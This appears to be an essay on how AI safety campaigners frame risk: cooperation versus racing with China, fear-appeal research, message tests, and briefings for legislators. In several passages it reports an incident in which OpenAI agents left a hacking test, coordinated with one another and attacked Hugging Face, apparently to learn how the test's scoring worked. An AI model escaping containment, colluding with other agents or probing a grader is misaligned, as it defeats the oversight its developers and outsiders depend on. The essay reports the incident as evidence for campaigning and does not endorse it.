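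In the essay that made the word "pacing" popular, Amodei uses it to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. He does not mean halting progress. He thinks there was little point in slowing down in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now, he argues, an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

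His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as some banks do for government supervisors. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law hinders such agreements. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

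The plan fits the two-developer game well. Evaluators inside a company let others see its restraint, and a company that admits them first gives its competitors a reason to expect reciprocity. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that, within days, Sam Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Amodei also presents the danger as shared by the whole industry. He asks every company to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it, although OpenAI's agents were responsible.

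Amodei uses a cooperative frame for his commercial rivals but a race frame for China. Falcucci objects that he calls the country "authoritarian", a "grave danger" and "militarily existential", and then expects it to negotiate. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists in the essay that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures to stop Chinese companies copying American models.

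Falcucci accepts that Amodei may be right about the threat and that export controls may be justified, but he objects to the emphasis. He cites a study which found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public more resistant to cooperating with them against common threats. He doesn't name the study, so readers can't check how large the effect was or which adversaries it concerned. He notes that it dealt with the public and not with the leaders who decide whether to cooperate. The claim is plausible, but campaigners shouldn't present it as an established finding about AI.

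In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) criticises the reasoning behind the language. He agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts rather than demonstrates that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He asks which capabilities the lead would involve, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, because if AI may escape human control, Amodei has no reason to assume that the United States would control the AI it won with.

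Amodei's defenders can reply that he was writing for Washington, where officials would dismiss a proposal that seemed to ignore China. They can also point out that he says openly what he believes. If he thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous, omitting that would make the essay less honest, and Chinese officials would still know he supports export controls.

The game offers a further defence of the controls. A country with a large lead risks less by holding back for a while, even if its rival races, so the lead raises the payoff for holding back alone, much as verification does. But the controls also make mutual restraint less attractive to China, because China stays behind if both countries slow down while the controls remain. Suppose this cuts China's payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 2, the same as it would get for racing alone. Restraint would then never give China a higher payoff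 than racing, however much it trusted the United States. An American who wants both the controls and an agreement therefore has to offer China something else, such as a date or condition for easing the controls.

The responses to the essay suggest that tone was only part of the problem. Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". That objection is mainly to the policy, and gentler wording would not have answered it. The hard language also failed to win over Trump, who immediately rejected a slowdown, though it may have worked better with members of Congress.

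### What came of the US-China AI dialogue

While company heads argued about pacing, the American and Chinese governments held the first dialogue on AI under their mechanism for economic and trade consultations, during trade negotiations in the United States in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. Xi Jinping visited Washington a few days later, and the governments announced that they would continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the purpose of the dialogue as exchanging views on "AI-related risks and benefits".

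The US and China didn't quite agree on what to call the subject. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. They still agreed on the channel, which suggests that negotiators can work together without a common vocabulary when the task is narrow enough.

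Trump said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" on AI development, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed a lead of at least a year over China and said he was not looking to share the technology.

Bessent described the talks more carefully in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries. He then said he wanted the two countries to use the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and keep human judgement in command. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

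The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. He added that competition between the countries would not affect this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網.

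These are real results, but they fall short of reciprocal restraint, in which a rival adopts a limit that others can verify. The incident channel doesn't require either country to give anything up. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The military commitment is a limit, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a human approved a strike or only watched it.

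There is also little sign that the talks covered the speed of development. IFP, an American think tank, wants the United States to use the talks to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. An incident channel could help indirectly, because if each government sends honest warnings for a few years, the other will have some evidence for estimating q.

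It's impossible to say how much cooperative language contributed to any of this. Both leaders also wanted to extend a truce in their trade war, which may explain the talks better. Still, Bessent's November speech is a useful model for campaigners because he both proposed joint work and talked about the rivalry.

### The charge of naivety

Critics of cooperative framing say it mistakes an adversary for a partner. Drexel, who defends the race narrative, expects very little cooperation from Beijing. If he is right and q is below the threshold, a developer in the game does worse by holding back. A campaigner can't refute this by pointing out that cooperation would be better for everyone, since that is true even in the version of the game where both developers race.

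A better reply is that conditional restraint doesn't depend on goodwill. The proposal is to hold back if inspectors can confirm that the other side is doing the same, and to resume if they find cheating. Ronald Reagan negotiated nuclear limits with a government he had called an evil empire. Miailhe cites a more recent case from November 2024, when the United States and China agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. However, that agreement required little sacrifice, since neither government was likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war. It shows that the two can agree on a shared danger, but it is little evidence of whether either would give up a commercial or military advantage.

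The cooperative case is weakest on verification, and an honest speaker will admit that inspectors can't yet confirm a slowdown in AI development the way they can confirm that a missile has been destroyed. Advocates should therefore first ask for the means of verification, such as evaluators inside companies and ways to monitor large data centres. A government can pay for these without slowing AI development, so even someone who expects China to cheat can support them.

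Verification also lets a speaker ask the audience for less optimism. Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans how likely it was that the United States and China could cooperate on several problems with AI. The average answers ranged from 40 per cent for preventing surveillance that violates civil liberties to 48 per cent for making AI systems act on human values. With the payoffs used above, such estimates justify restraint only with verification. The payoffs are invented, so this is only an illustration of how people could come to support restraint without thinking any better of China.

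Racing also rests on a hopeful assumption, that the winner will be able to control what it has built. Karpf, who distrusts Amodei's plan for other reasons, agrees with him that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Anyone who doubts that China would keep a promise under such pressure should also ask whether American companies will test their systems carefully while racing one another.

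### Rewriting a race-framed paragraph

Anthropic has published a paper with two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, and one of its paragraphs is a good example of race framing. It says that America and its allies compete in AI from a position of great strength, because companies in democratic countries have built "the tools for AI dominance". It concludes that their main task is not to squander this advantage, and "to decide not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up", meaning the Chinese Communist Party. The same subject could be put in cooperative terms as follows:

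> The United States and its allies have more computing power for advanced AI than China does, and the two sides will keep competing for customers and military strength. But neither knows how to guarantee control of the systems its companies hope to build. AI agents have already broken into the computers of a company that nobody told them to attack, and a more capable group of agents could do great damage in both countries. The United States should keep its controls on advanced chips for now and use the time its lead provides to test its own models. It should also offer China limits that the two countries adopt together and that inspectors can check, and say which controls it would ease in return. If China refuses, or inspectors catch it cheating, the United States can withdraw with most of its lead intact.

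The rewritten paragraph still describes a rivalry and includes the American lead and the chip controls, but the lead now provides time for caution and something to bargain with. The sentences about AI agents show the shared loss, and the offer of inspected limits makes reciprocity believable. For readers who expect China to cheat, the last sentence describes what happens if it does.

The new paragraph changes more than the wording, because it recommends a negotiation that the old one doesn't mention. A reader who thinks American dominance is the safest outcome will reject that recommendation however it is worded. Some readers in Beijing will dislike the chip controls, but they already know about them and would have little reason to trust a version that left them out.

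Zhang and Dafoe's participants supported both inspected limits and military spending, so a campaign that tests the two paragraphs on voters should ask a single question that makes them choose between the two policies.

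## How much to say about extinction, and how frightening to be

A cooperative message has to convince listeners that even the winner of an AI race could be harmed, so it must explain what could go wrong. A speaker can talk about lost jobs, a crippling cyberattack or the death of everyone on Earth, and can describe any of these calmly or vividly. Researchers have studied such choices for decades, mostly in health campaigns. They use the term *fear appeal* for a message that describes a threat in order to change people's attitudes or behavior.

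### When fear leads to action

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). Earlier theories could explain why frightening messages often worked, but not why some backfired. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes two judgements that people make, one after the other.

People first judge the threat, meaning how bad it would be and how likely it is to affect them. If they think it trivial or irrelevant, they pay no further attention. If they think it serious, they then judge their *efficacy*, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether they are able to take it. People who think they can avert the danger try to do so, while those who think they can't try to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is manipulating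 them. Witte uses the term "critical point" for where perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy.

| What a listener believes | What the model predicts |
|---|---|
| "AI won't do anything to me." | She ignores the message |
| "AI could kill my family, and nobody can stop it." | She avoids the subject or dismisses the speaker |
| "AI could kill my family, but a testing law would help and my senator might vote for it." | She contacts her senator |

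According to the model, making a message more frightening without offering a better remedy can push people past the critical point. A listener who was about to write to her senator may give up if she hears that AI will kill everyone within five years and that the companies are too powerful to stop.

A message can also fail because people don't feel threatened. In 1988 American health officials urged most households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but few people took it, because they underestimated the danger and assumed their own homes had less radon than average.

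Witte's other example is the Chernobyl nuclear accident, after which European governments assured people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11 per cent of people wanted information about the risk of an accident. Another 40 per cent wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened, and 43 per cent wanted to know about preventing accidents and the effects of radioactivity. Most of these people wanted to know about remedies, which the governments' reassurances had left out.

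The model fits AI imperfectly because Witte designed it largely for dangers that individuals can do something about. Nobody can protect their own household from superintelligence the way they can protect their skin with sunscreen. The remedy is a law or a treaty, so a listener has to believe both that it would work and that her letter or vote would help bring it about. Witte also counts angry protests by people who live next to a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear, but a campaigner for AI safety might count a protest as a success.

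### How large the effects are

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. They compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, with an effect size of d = 0.29, where

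d = (average of the frightened group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

If people's answers follow a bell curve, this effect puts the average member of the frightened group above about 61 per cent of the comparison group. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

Messages worked better when they included a statement about efficacy, as Witte's model predicts. Messages without one were only weaker, and Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Results varied widely between experiments. In one of the larger experiments, by Wong and Cappella, a frightening message had no effect (d = −0.01) when it included little about efficacy and a large effect (d = 0.81) when it included more.

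In their 21 comparisons of strong and moderate fear appeals, the strong ones did no worse overall, but the evidence that they did better was mixed. Fear appeals worked better for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for lasting changes of habit. By analogy, a campaigner should probably ask for one phone call rather than a lasting commitment.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two parts of efficacy, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. The effect was 0.35 when a message said the recommended action worked and 0.18 when it didn't say so. Telling people they were capable of the action made no clear difference (0.29 with the statement, 0.31 without). If this holds for AI, a speaker should spend more time on why a testing law would reduce the danger than on how easy it is to call a legislator. However, only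 one study in their collection varied the two kinds of statement independently, so they may have missed an effect of telling people they are capable.

Most of this evidence comes from messages about subjects like smoking, cancer and HIV. Only 11 of Bigsby and Albarracín's comparisons concerned the environment or society, the category closest to AI policy, and their average effect was 0.06. That would put the average member of the frightened group above 52 per cent of the comparison group.

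Many of the studies also measured people's intentions rather than their actions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study adding a fear appeal made no difference. Overall, the research gives campaigners little reason to expect that a frightening message will backfire or that fear alone will lead to much action.

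### Eighteen messages about AI

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues compared 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In their MaxDiff test, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times, enough for a fairly precise ranking.

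| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent from one message to another |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest, with most appeal to Trump voters and the oldest participants |
| Inequality | Participants tended to pick these messages as least compelling, though people aged 25 to 34 responded to them most strongly |
| Mental health | Low on average because of one unpopular message |
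| Extinction | Lowest overall, and worst or second worst in most groups |

The extinction theme did best among people aged 18 to 24, but even they ranked it fourth of the six themes. On jobs and children, messages that described a risk did better than those that cited a consensus or told an emotional story.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor result on extinction. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects and haven't tested them on AI. The evidence for the first explanation is weaker than they suggest. It relies on terror management theory, according to which people reminded of death defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. Tannenbaum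 and colleagues tested the theory's predictions about when mentioning death makes a fear appeal more or less effective, and found no support for them.

The 1983 film *The Day After*, about nuclear war, is a possible counterexample to the third explanation, because it got people to engage with a catastrophe that had never happened. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima, and that millions had lived through the bombing of other cities. This reply makes their theory more useful to campaigners, because it implies that a real event could make extinction easier to imagine.

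MaxDiff scores are only relative, so the ranking doesn't show whether messages about jobs or extinction change minds. The researchers also didn't check whether anybody signed a petition. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own employment with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone could therefore rank a message about jobs first and still take no political action.

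Three messages are also a small sample of what a speaker could say about extinction. The mental health theme scored badly mainly because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning participants picked its other messages as best about as often as worst. Other wordings might change the result for extinction too, though moving it from last place to first would probably take more than one good message.

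The ranking is useful to a campaigner who has only one sentence on a petition form. It is less useful to someone planning a speech, who can cover several themes and use a familiar harm to lead up to an unfamiliar one.

### From present harms to catastrophe

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an attempt to do this. In July and August 2026 the research firm ran two rounds of dial tests in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script that worked with all of them had four stages:

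1. It began with problems that people already see, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and the loss of privacy.
2. It described a real incident in which AI agents broke out of a test.
3. It moved on to future dangers, including people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or gain power over others, and AI that threatens humanity by itself.
4. It ended with specific rules, such as government testing, compulsory reports of incidents and a "kill switch" for a crisis.

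The incident was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a test of hacking ability, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR investigated and reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked.

The July script tried to make catastrophe plausible by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which worked fairly well with liberals but not with conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of the break-in and reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Dangers that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed real. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, and many were horrified.

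In the August script, the speaker also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. Participants responded by mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films lead people to see AI takeover as a blockbuster plot. In these groups, though, the films seem to have given people a familiar point of reference, perhaps because the speaker raised the comparison first and then described a real event.

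Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific rules to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the rules would work, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that nothing would make China restrain itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. These reactions all concern response efficacy, the belief that a remedy works, which also mattered most in Bigsby and Albarracín's meta-analysis.

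These findings come from a small number of focus groups. Engagious had no control group and doesn't report how many people took part. The firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the more successful claim that AI is dehumanising. The incident is the most likely reason for the improvement, but only a randomised experiment could confirm it.

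Engagious also found in July that participants supported six proposed rules whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. A campaigner who wants only those rules may not need to mention extinction. Someone who wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence probably does need to, because lost jobs and harmful chatbots are weak reasons for such a drastic measure.

### Fear and vivid stories in messages about AI

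There are fewer experiments on messages about AI. In one, a master's student wrote three articles about existential risk from AI, one meant to arouse fear, another hope and the third both. She asked participants which emotions they felt and found that fear was an important influence on their responses. Republicans already saw more risk in AI but were less willing to support regulation, so frightening them further may not be the best way to win their support.

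The study is weak evidence that fear caused the responses, because it used only one article for each kind of emotion and the articles differed in other ways too. The student partly dealt with this by using the emotions people reported, but people who already worried about AI may also have felt more fear as they read. She cautioned against drawing firm recommendations from her study alone.

A frightening message can describe one victim or give statistics. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, with 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each participant read a short story about a harm such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes or a chemical weapon designed with AI. Some versions followed a single victim, while others used statistics to show the scale of the problem. Concern rose after every story, and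 slightly more after those about a single victim.

The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.016) but small, at 0.06 points on the scale of concern. In a further analysis, vividness explained most of it, since participants had rated the stories about individuals as more vivid. The difference did not come from the stories making the danger seem more controllable. In terms of Witte's model, a vivid story may make a threat feel more real, but the speaker still has to explain what can be done about it.

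Extinction is hard to describe through one victim because it would affect everybody and hasn't happened. But the most compelling story in Ward's experiment, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was invented, while the others came from news reports. A speaker can therefore use a fictional example, as long as she says that it is fictional. The researchers warn that a story can be too vivid, and suggest that the television series *Chernobyl* may have been so about nuclear power.

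### Distraction, fatalism and violence

Some critics object that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw different accounts of AI's risks, and those who saw apocalyptic warnings remained highly concerned about present problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich press release that public debate shouldn't be "either-or" about immediate and future risks.

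*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the result as part of a wider pattern, in which people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about others too. It adds that Hoes can hardly have been biased in favour of extinction warnings, because she called them "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result.

The experiments answer the objection as it applies to the public's worries, but not James O'Sullivan's version, which is about governments' priorities. A legislature has limited time and money, and can still deal with only the more dramatic of two problems when voters worry equally about both. To test this, researchers would have to examine bills, budgets and the work of regulators.

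Another objection is that talk of extinction makes people fatalistic. Witte's model gives a reason to expect this when a speaker offers no remedy, and some poll results are consistent with it. In The Argument's survey, most voters who thought AI was likely to cause extinction didn't name it among their top two issues. Some may have given up hope, but others may have thought the danger was far off or hardly considered their answer.

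Tannenbaum and colleagues found no evidence that frightening messages backfire. That is reassuring, but the messages in their meta-analysis generally recommended something people could do for themselves, so the finding may not apply to a message that everyone will die and nobody can prevent it. Speakers can reduce the risk of fatalism by not calling disaster certain unless they believe it is, and by naming a remedy every time they describe the danger.

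The most serious objection is that warnings of extinction may encourage violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that on 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He was reportedly carrying a document listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had posted about existential risk from AI earlier that year, and had reportedly written 34 messages over about two years on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development.

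These reports indicate that the suspect was interested in extinction risk. They don't establish that he carried out the attack, or that fear of extinction was the motive. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

Transformer suggests that to a radicalised young man who believes superintelligence will kill everyone, burning down an executive's house might seem the lesser evil. The concern is reasonable, since people have justified violence for other causes this way. But one case can't show that warnings about extinction make violence more likely, and a great many people have heard such warnings without attacking anyone. Many people who celebrated the attack online were outside the AI safety movement. Transformer compares them with people who celebrated the killing of a health insurance executive in 2024, and quotes the journalist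 Brian Merchant, who attributes the reaction to a belief that billionaire AI executives are accountable to no one. A campaign that talks only about jobs and greed could also direct anger at individuals.

Campaigners therefore have reason to take precautions whichever harm they emphasise, such as condemning violence plainly, criticising decisions and laws instead of portraying executives as monsters, and giving frightened people something lawful and useful to do. Transformer argues that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning the public before building a broad coalition that could turn anxiety and anger into political action.

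### Whether it is honest to lead with jobs or children

A campaigner whose greatest fear is extinction may still talk mainly about jobs, because messages about jobs scored highest. Some people consider this misleading, since jobs aren't the speaker's real reason for campaigning. Others see it as starting from what the audience already cares about.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, argued for bluntness in a communications strategy it published in 2024. It aims to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI reasons that politicians normally make laws by trading concessions, which would leave any law too weak to keep people alive. It believes that legislators will hold out for a strong enough law only if they understand that superintelligence would kill everyone, including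 their own children. A softer message might win their votes for a weaker law, but MIRI thinks that wouldn't be enough.

This bluntness suits MIRI's goal. If only a worldwide shutdown would work, talking about chatbots and children can at best lead to a law that falls short of one. Campaigners who think that testing, audits and slower development would greatly reduce the danger have less reason to be blunt, because people who have never thought about extinction can support those measures too.

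Trippenbach and colleagues think that messages as stark as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, catch attention but that most people will then dismiss them. They would start with present harms and work towards laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. For example, public anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmental policy, in which separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one political cause.

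They also admit that the plan could stall. Legislators might respond to the suicides with parental controls or age limits, after which public concern would fade and the most dangerous systems would be unaffected. MIRI fears a weak compromise much like this. To prevent it, campaigners would have to keep explaining why a law about chatbots isn't enough, and eventually they would have to mention catastrophe.

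Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, defends starting with people's present worries. "These are the things that people are feeling right now," he told Transformer, adding that this doesn't mean "they don't believe in Skynet", the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. If McCoy is right, advocates can talk about jobs first without hiding anything, because many listeners already worry about both jobs and hostile AI.

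The AI safety movement has tried saying little to the public before. According to Transformer, many of its members preferred private meetings with officials and executives, partly because they feared publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. Transformer argues that this secretiveness bred distrust on all sides and left the public debate to industry lobbyists and populist politicians. In a survey two years earlier, the main complaints of 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community included insularity and overly theoretical arguments. A campaign that hid its main concern behind a more popular one could cause the same distrust.

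Avoiding the subject of extinction also carries a practical risk. Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy, so a lobbyist can read it aloud at a hearing on children's safety and ask a witness whether she is really there about extinction. If she has already told the committee that she worries about both, she can say yes. If she has avoided the subject, she will look as though she was hiding something, even if everything she said about children was true.

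Speakers can choose which of their real concerns to discuss first without deceiving anyone. They mislead people when they claim a concern they don't have, imply that a lesser concern is their main one, or deny their main fear when someone asks. A parent who worries about both chatbots and extinction can honestly talk only about chatbots at a school event. A lobbyist who thinks job losses don't matter shouldn't claim to worry about them just because that message is popular with audiences.

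Candour also means stating the probability one believes. MIRI's leaders are close to certain that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so the book's title is a sincere statement of their view. The same claim would be misleading from a campaigner who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent. She could honestly say instead that a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying is far too high, which is alarming enough.

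In the Engagious groups, a script that began with familiar harms and then said that AI might threaten humanity on its own still won over both liberals and conservatives. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that a speaker with a few minutes can be candid about the threat and still be heard.

### A drafted message

The following message is for someone whose main fear is extinction and who is speaking at a public meeting. The speaker starts with worries the audience probably already has, but states their main fear in the second sentence. They rely on an incident rather than warnings from executives, explain why the remedy would help, and ask for a single action. The message follows from the evidence above, but nobody has tested the wording.

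> You may already worry about AI taking people's jobs, or about what chatbots are doing to our children. I worry about those things too, but I'm most frightened that companies will build AI they can't control, and that it could kill us all. Experts disagree about how likely that is. In a large survey, half of the AI researchers put the chance at 5 per cent or more. I know this sounds like science fiction, but this July, hundreds of AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked another company's computers. Nobody had told them to do it, and they were far less capable than the agents these companies hope to build next. We can do something about this. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until it has shown regulators that the medicine is safe. Congress should make AI companies do the same, with tests by independent experts and a government that can block a release. Tests won't catch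 everything, but they give us a chance to find a dangerous system while people can still switch it off. Would you please call your representative this week and ask, "Will you vote for independent safety tests before companies release their most powerful AI?" If you tell us the answer, we can publish it before the vote.

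## Choosing the audience and the speaker

The right audience for a message depends on who can deliver the campaigner's goal. Only legislators can pass a testing law, while AI company executives decide whether to delay a model, and their staff can pressure them. Once a campaigner knows who can deliver the goal, she can find out what those people already believe and whom they trust. She can also fit her request to them. A representative needs to know what to do next and why, so a message that ends by asking people to call their representative is no use in a meeting with one.

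García Martínez briefs British politicians for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. She can change the emphasis for each audience, but her claims have to stay the same. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she advises, "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." Politicians talk to each other, and one who hears that a colleague got a different story will stop trusting her.

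### The general public

A campaign that wants letters, petitions and protests needs to find the people most likely to take part. The Seismic Foundation tried to do this with its 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Respondents saw fifteen pairs of opposed statements and placed themselves on a scale between the two statements in each pair.
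2. The researchers combined answers that tended to go together into a smaller number of dimensions, so that several questions about the same attitude wouldn't dominate the result. The first three dimensions captured 49 per cent of the variation.
3. A clustering program sorted people with similar positions on these dimensions into twenty groups.
4. The researchers picked five groups that worried more about AI or expected it to affect their jobs, and that were also more likely to take civic action.
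5. They gave priority to two of the five, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and the "World Guardians".

Tech-Positive Urbanites number about 20.2 million across the five countries. They tend to be highly educated, and most have mid-level office jobs, often technical ones. They use AI a lot and trust it more than most people do, but they are twice as likely as the average respondent to say AI could soon do almost everything in their job. The 31.2 million World Guardians are wealthier, slightly older and socially progressive. They worry less about their own jobs and more about future generations, and 60 per cent of them want more regulation of AI, the highest share of any group.

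These profiles suggest talking to the first group about their jobs and to the second about society, for example AI in warfare, which worries 57 per cent of them. But Trippenbach and colleagues report the results of their message test by characteristics such as age and vote, not by segment, so the match between message and group is untested. They also searched twenty groups for the most promising, so some of that promise may be due to chance.

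The two groups contain 51.4 million people, or about 11 per cent of the roughly 470 million adults in the five countries. They are too few to form a majority themselves, but mobilising them could lead to one, because research on elections going back to the 1940s found that people take many of their political views from well-informed acquaintances. In the United States, a majority already supports safety testing, so campaigners there mainly need people who care enough to demand it.

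AI safety could come to look like a cause for educated progressives, and the nanotechnology experiments suggest that people with other values might then turn against it. A campaign that needs votes from both parties should therefore recruit some of its most visible supporters from outside these two groups, even if they are harder to find.

Communicators often make the mistake of addressing the public in the language of politicians. Diffusion found that British politicians and other elites describe AI in terms of journeys, races and war, while the public talks about brains, machines, monsters and fakes. The most common elite metaphor, AI as a journey or path, made up only 2.3 per cent of the public's descriptions.

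### Voters of the left and right

Campaigners who want AI to become an election issue have to persuade voters in both parties to care about it, which is easier while neither party has a settled position. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that political ideology predicted people's views of climate science much better than their views of AI. Tech Policy Press' *Mapping California's AI Tribes From Optimists to Alarmed Populists* reports that Californians' attitudes to AI didn't divide neatly by party, age or income.

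Politicians within one party disagree too. According to *AI Tech Brief*, a senior House Democrat called in June 2026 for a freeze on data centre construction, while Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from the same state, wanted to keep building so that America could lead. A campaigner who assumes that all Democrats want a freeze will choose the wrong message for Gottheimer's supporters.

One core message may work for both the left and the right. The Engagious script worked with both in focus groups, although conservatives wanted specific rules and liberals wanted to know who would enforce them. In its *UK AI Compass*, based on a survey of 2,911 adults and five focus groups, Diffusion claims to have found language that works with supporters of both Reform UK, on the right, and the Greens, on the left. Neither firm has shown that its wording changes votes.

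The worst mistake would be to tie AI safety to one party for a short-term gain. A speech that blames Republicans for unsafe AI may please a Democratic audience but makes it harder for a Republican senator to support a testing bill.

### Legislators and officials

ControlAI's British campaign is the best-documented attempt to persuade legislators about extinction risk. Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to their staff alone. Of the parliamentarians, about 42 per cent sat in the House of Commons and 35 per cent in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

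She asked them to support a public statement. It says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should introduce the binding regulation it has promised. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed it by February 2026, although several staffers and MPs had warned her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

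The wording probably helped, because signatories endorse an accurate report of what experts have said and a promise the government has already made, and don't have to estimate the chance of extinction themselves. García Martínez also describes a snowball effect. The first ten supporters were the hardest to get, and numbers then grew steadily with each round of briefings. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing her to colleagues.

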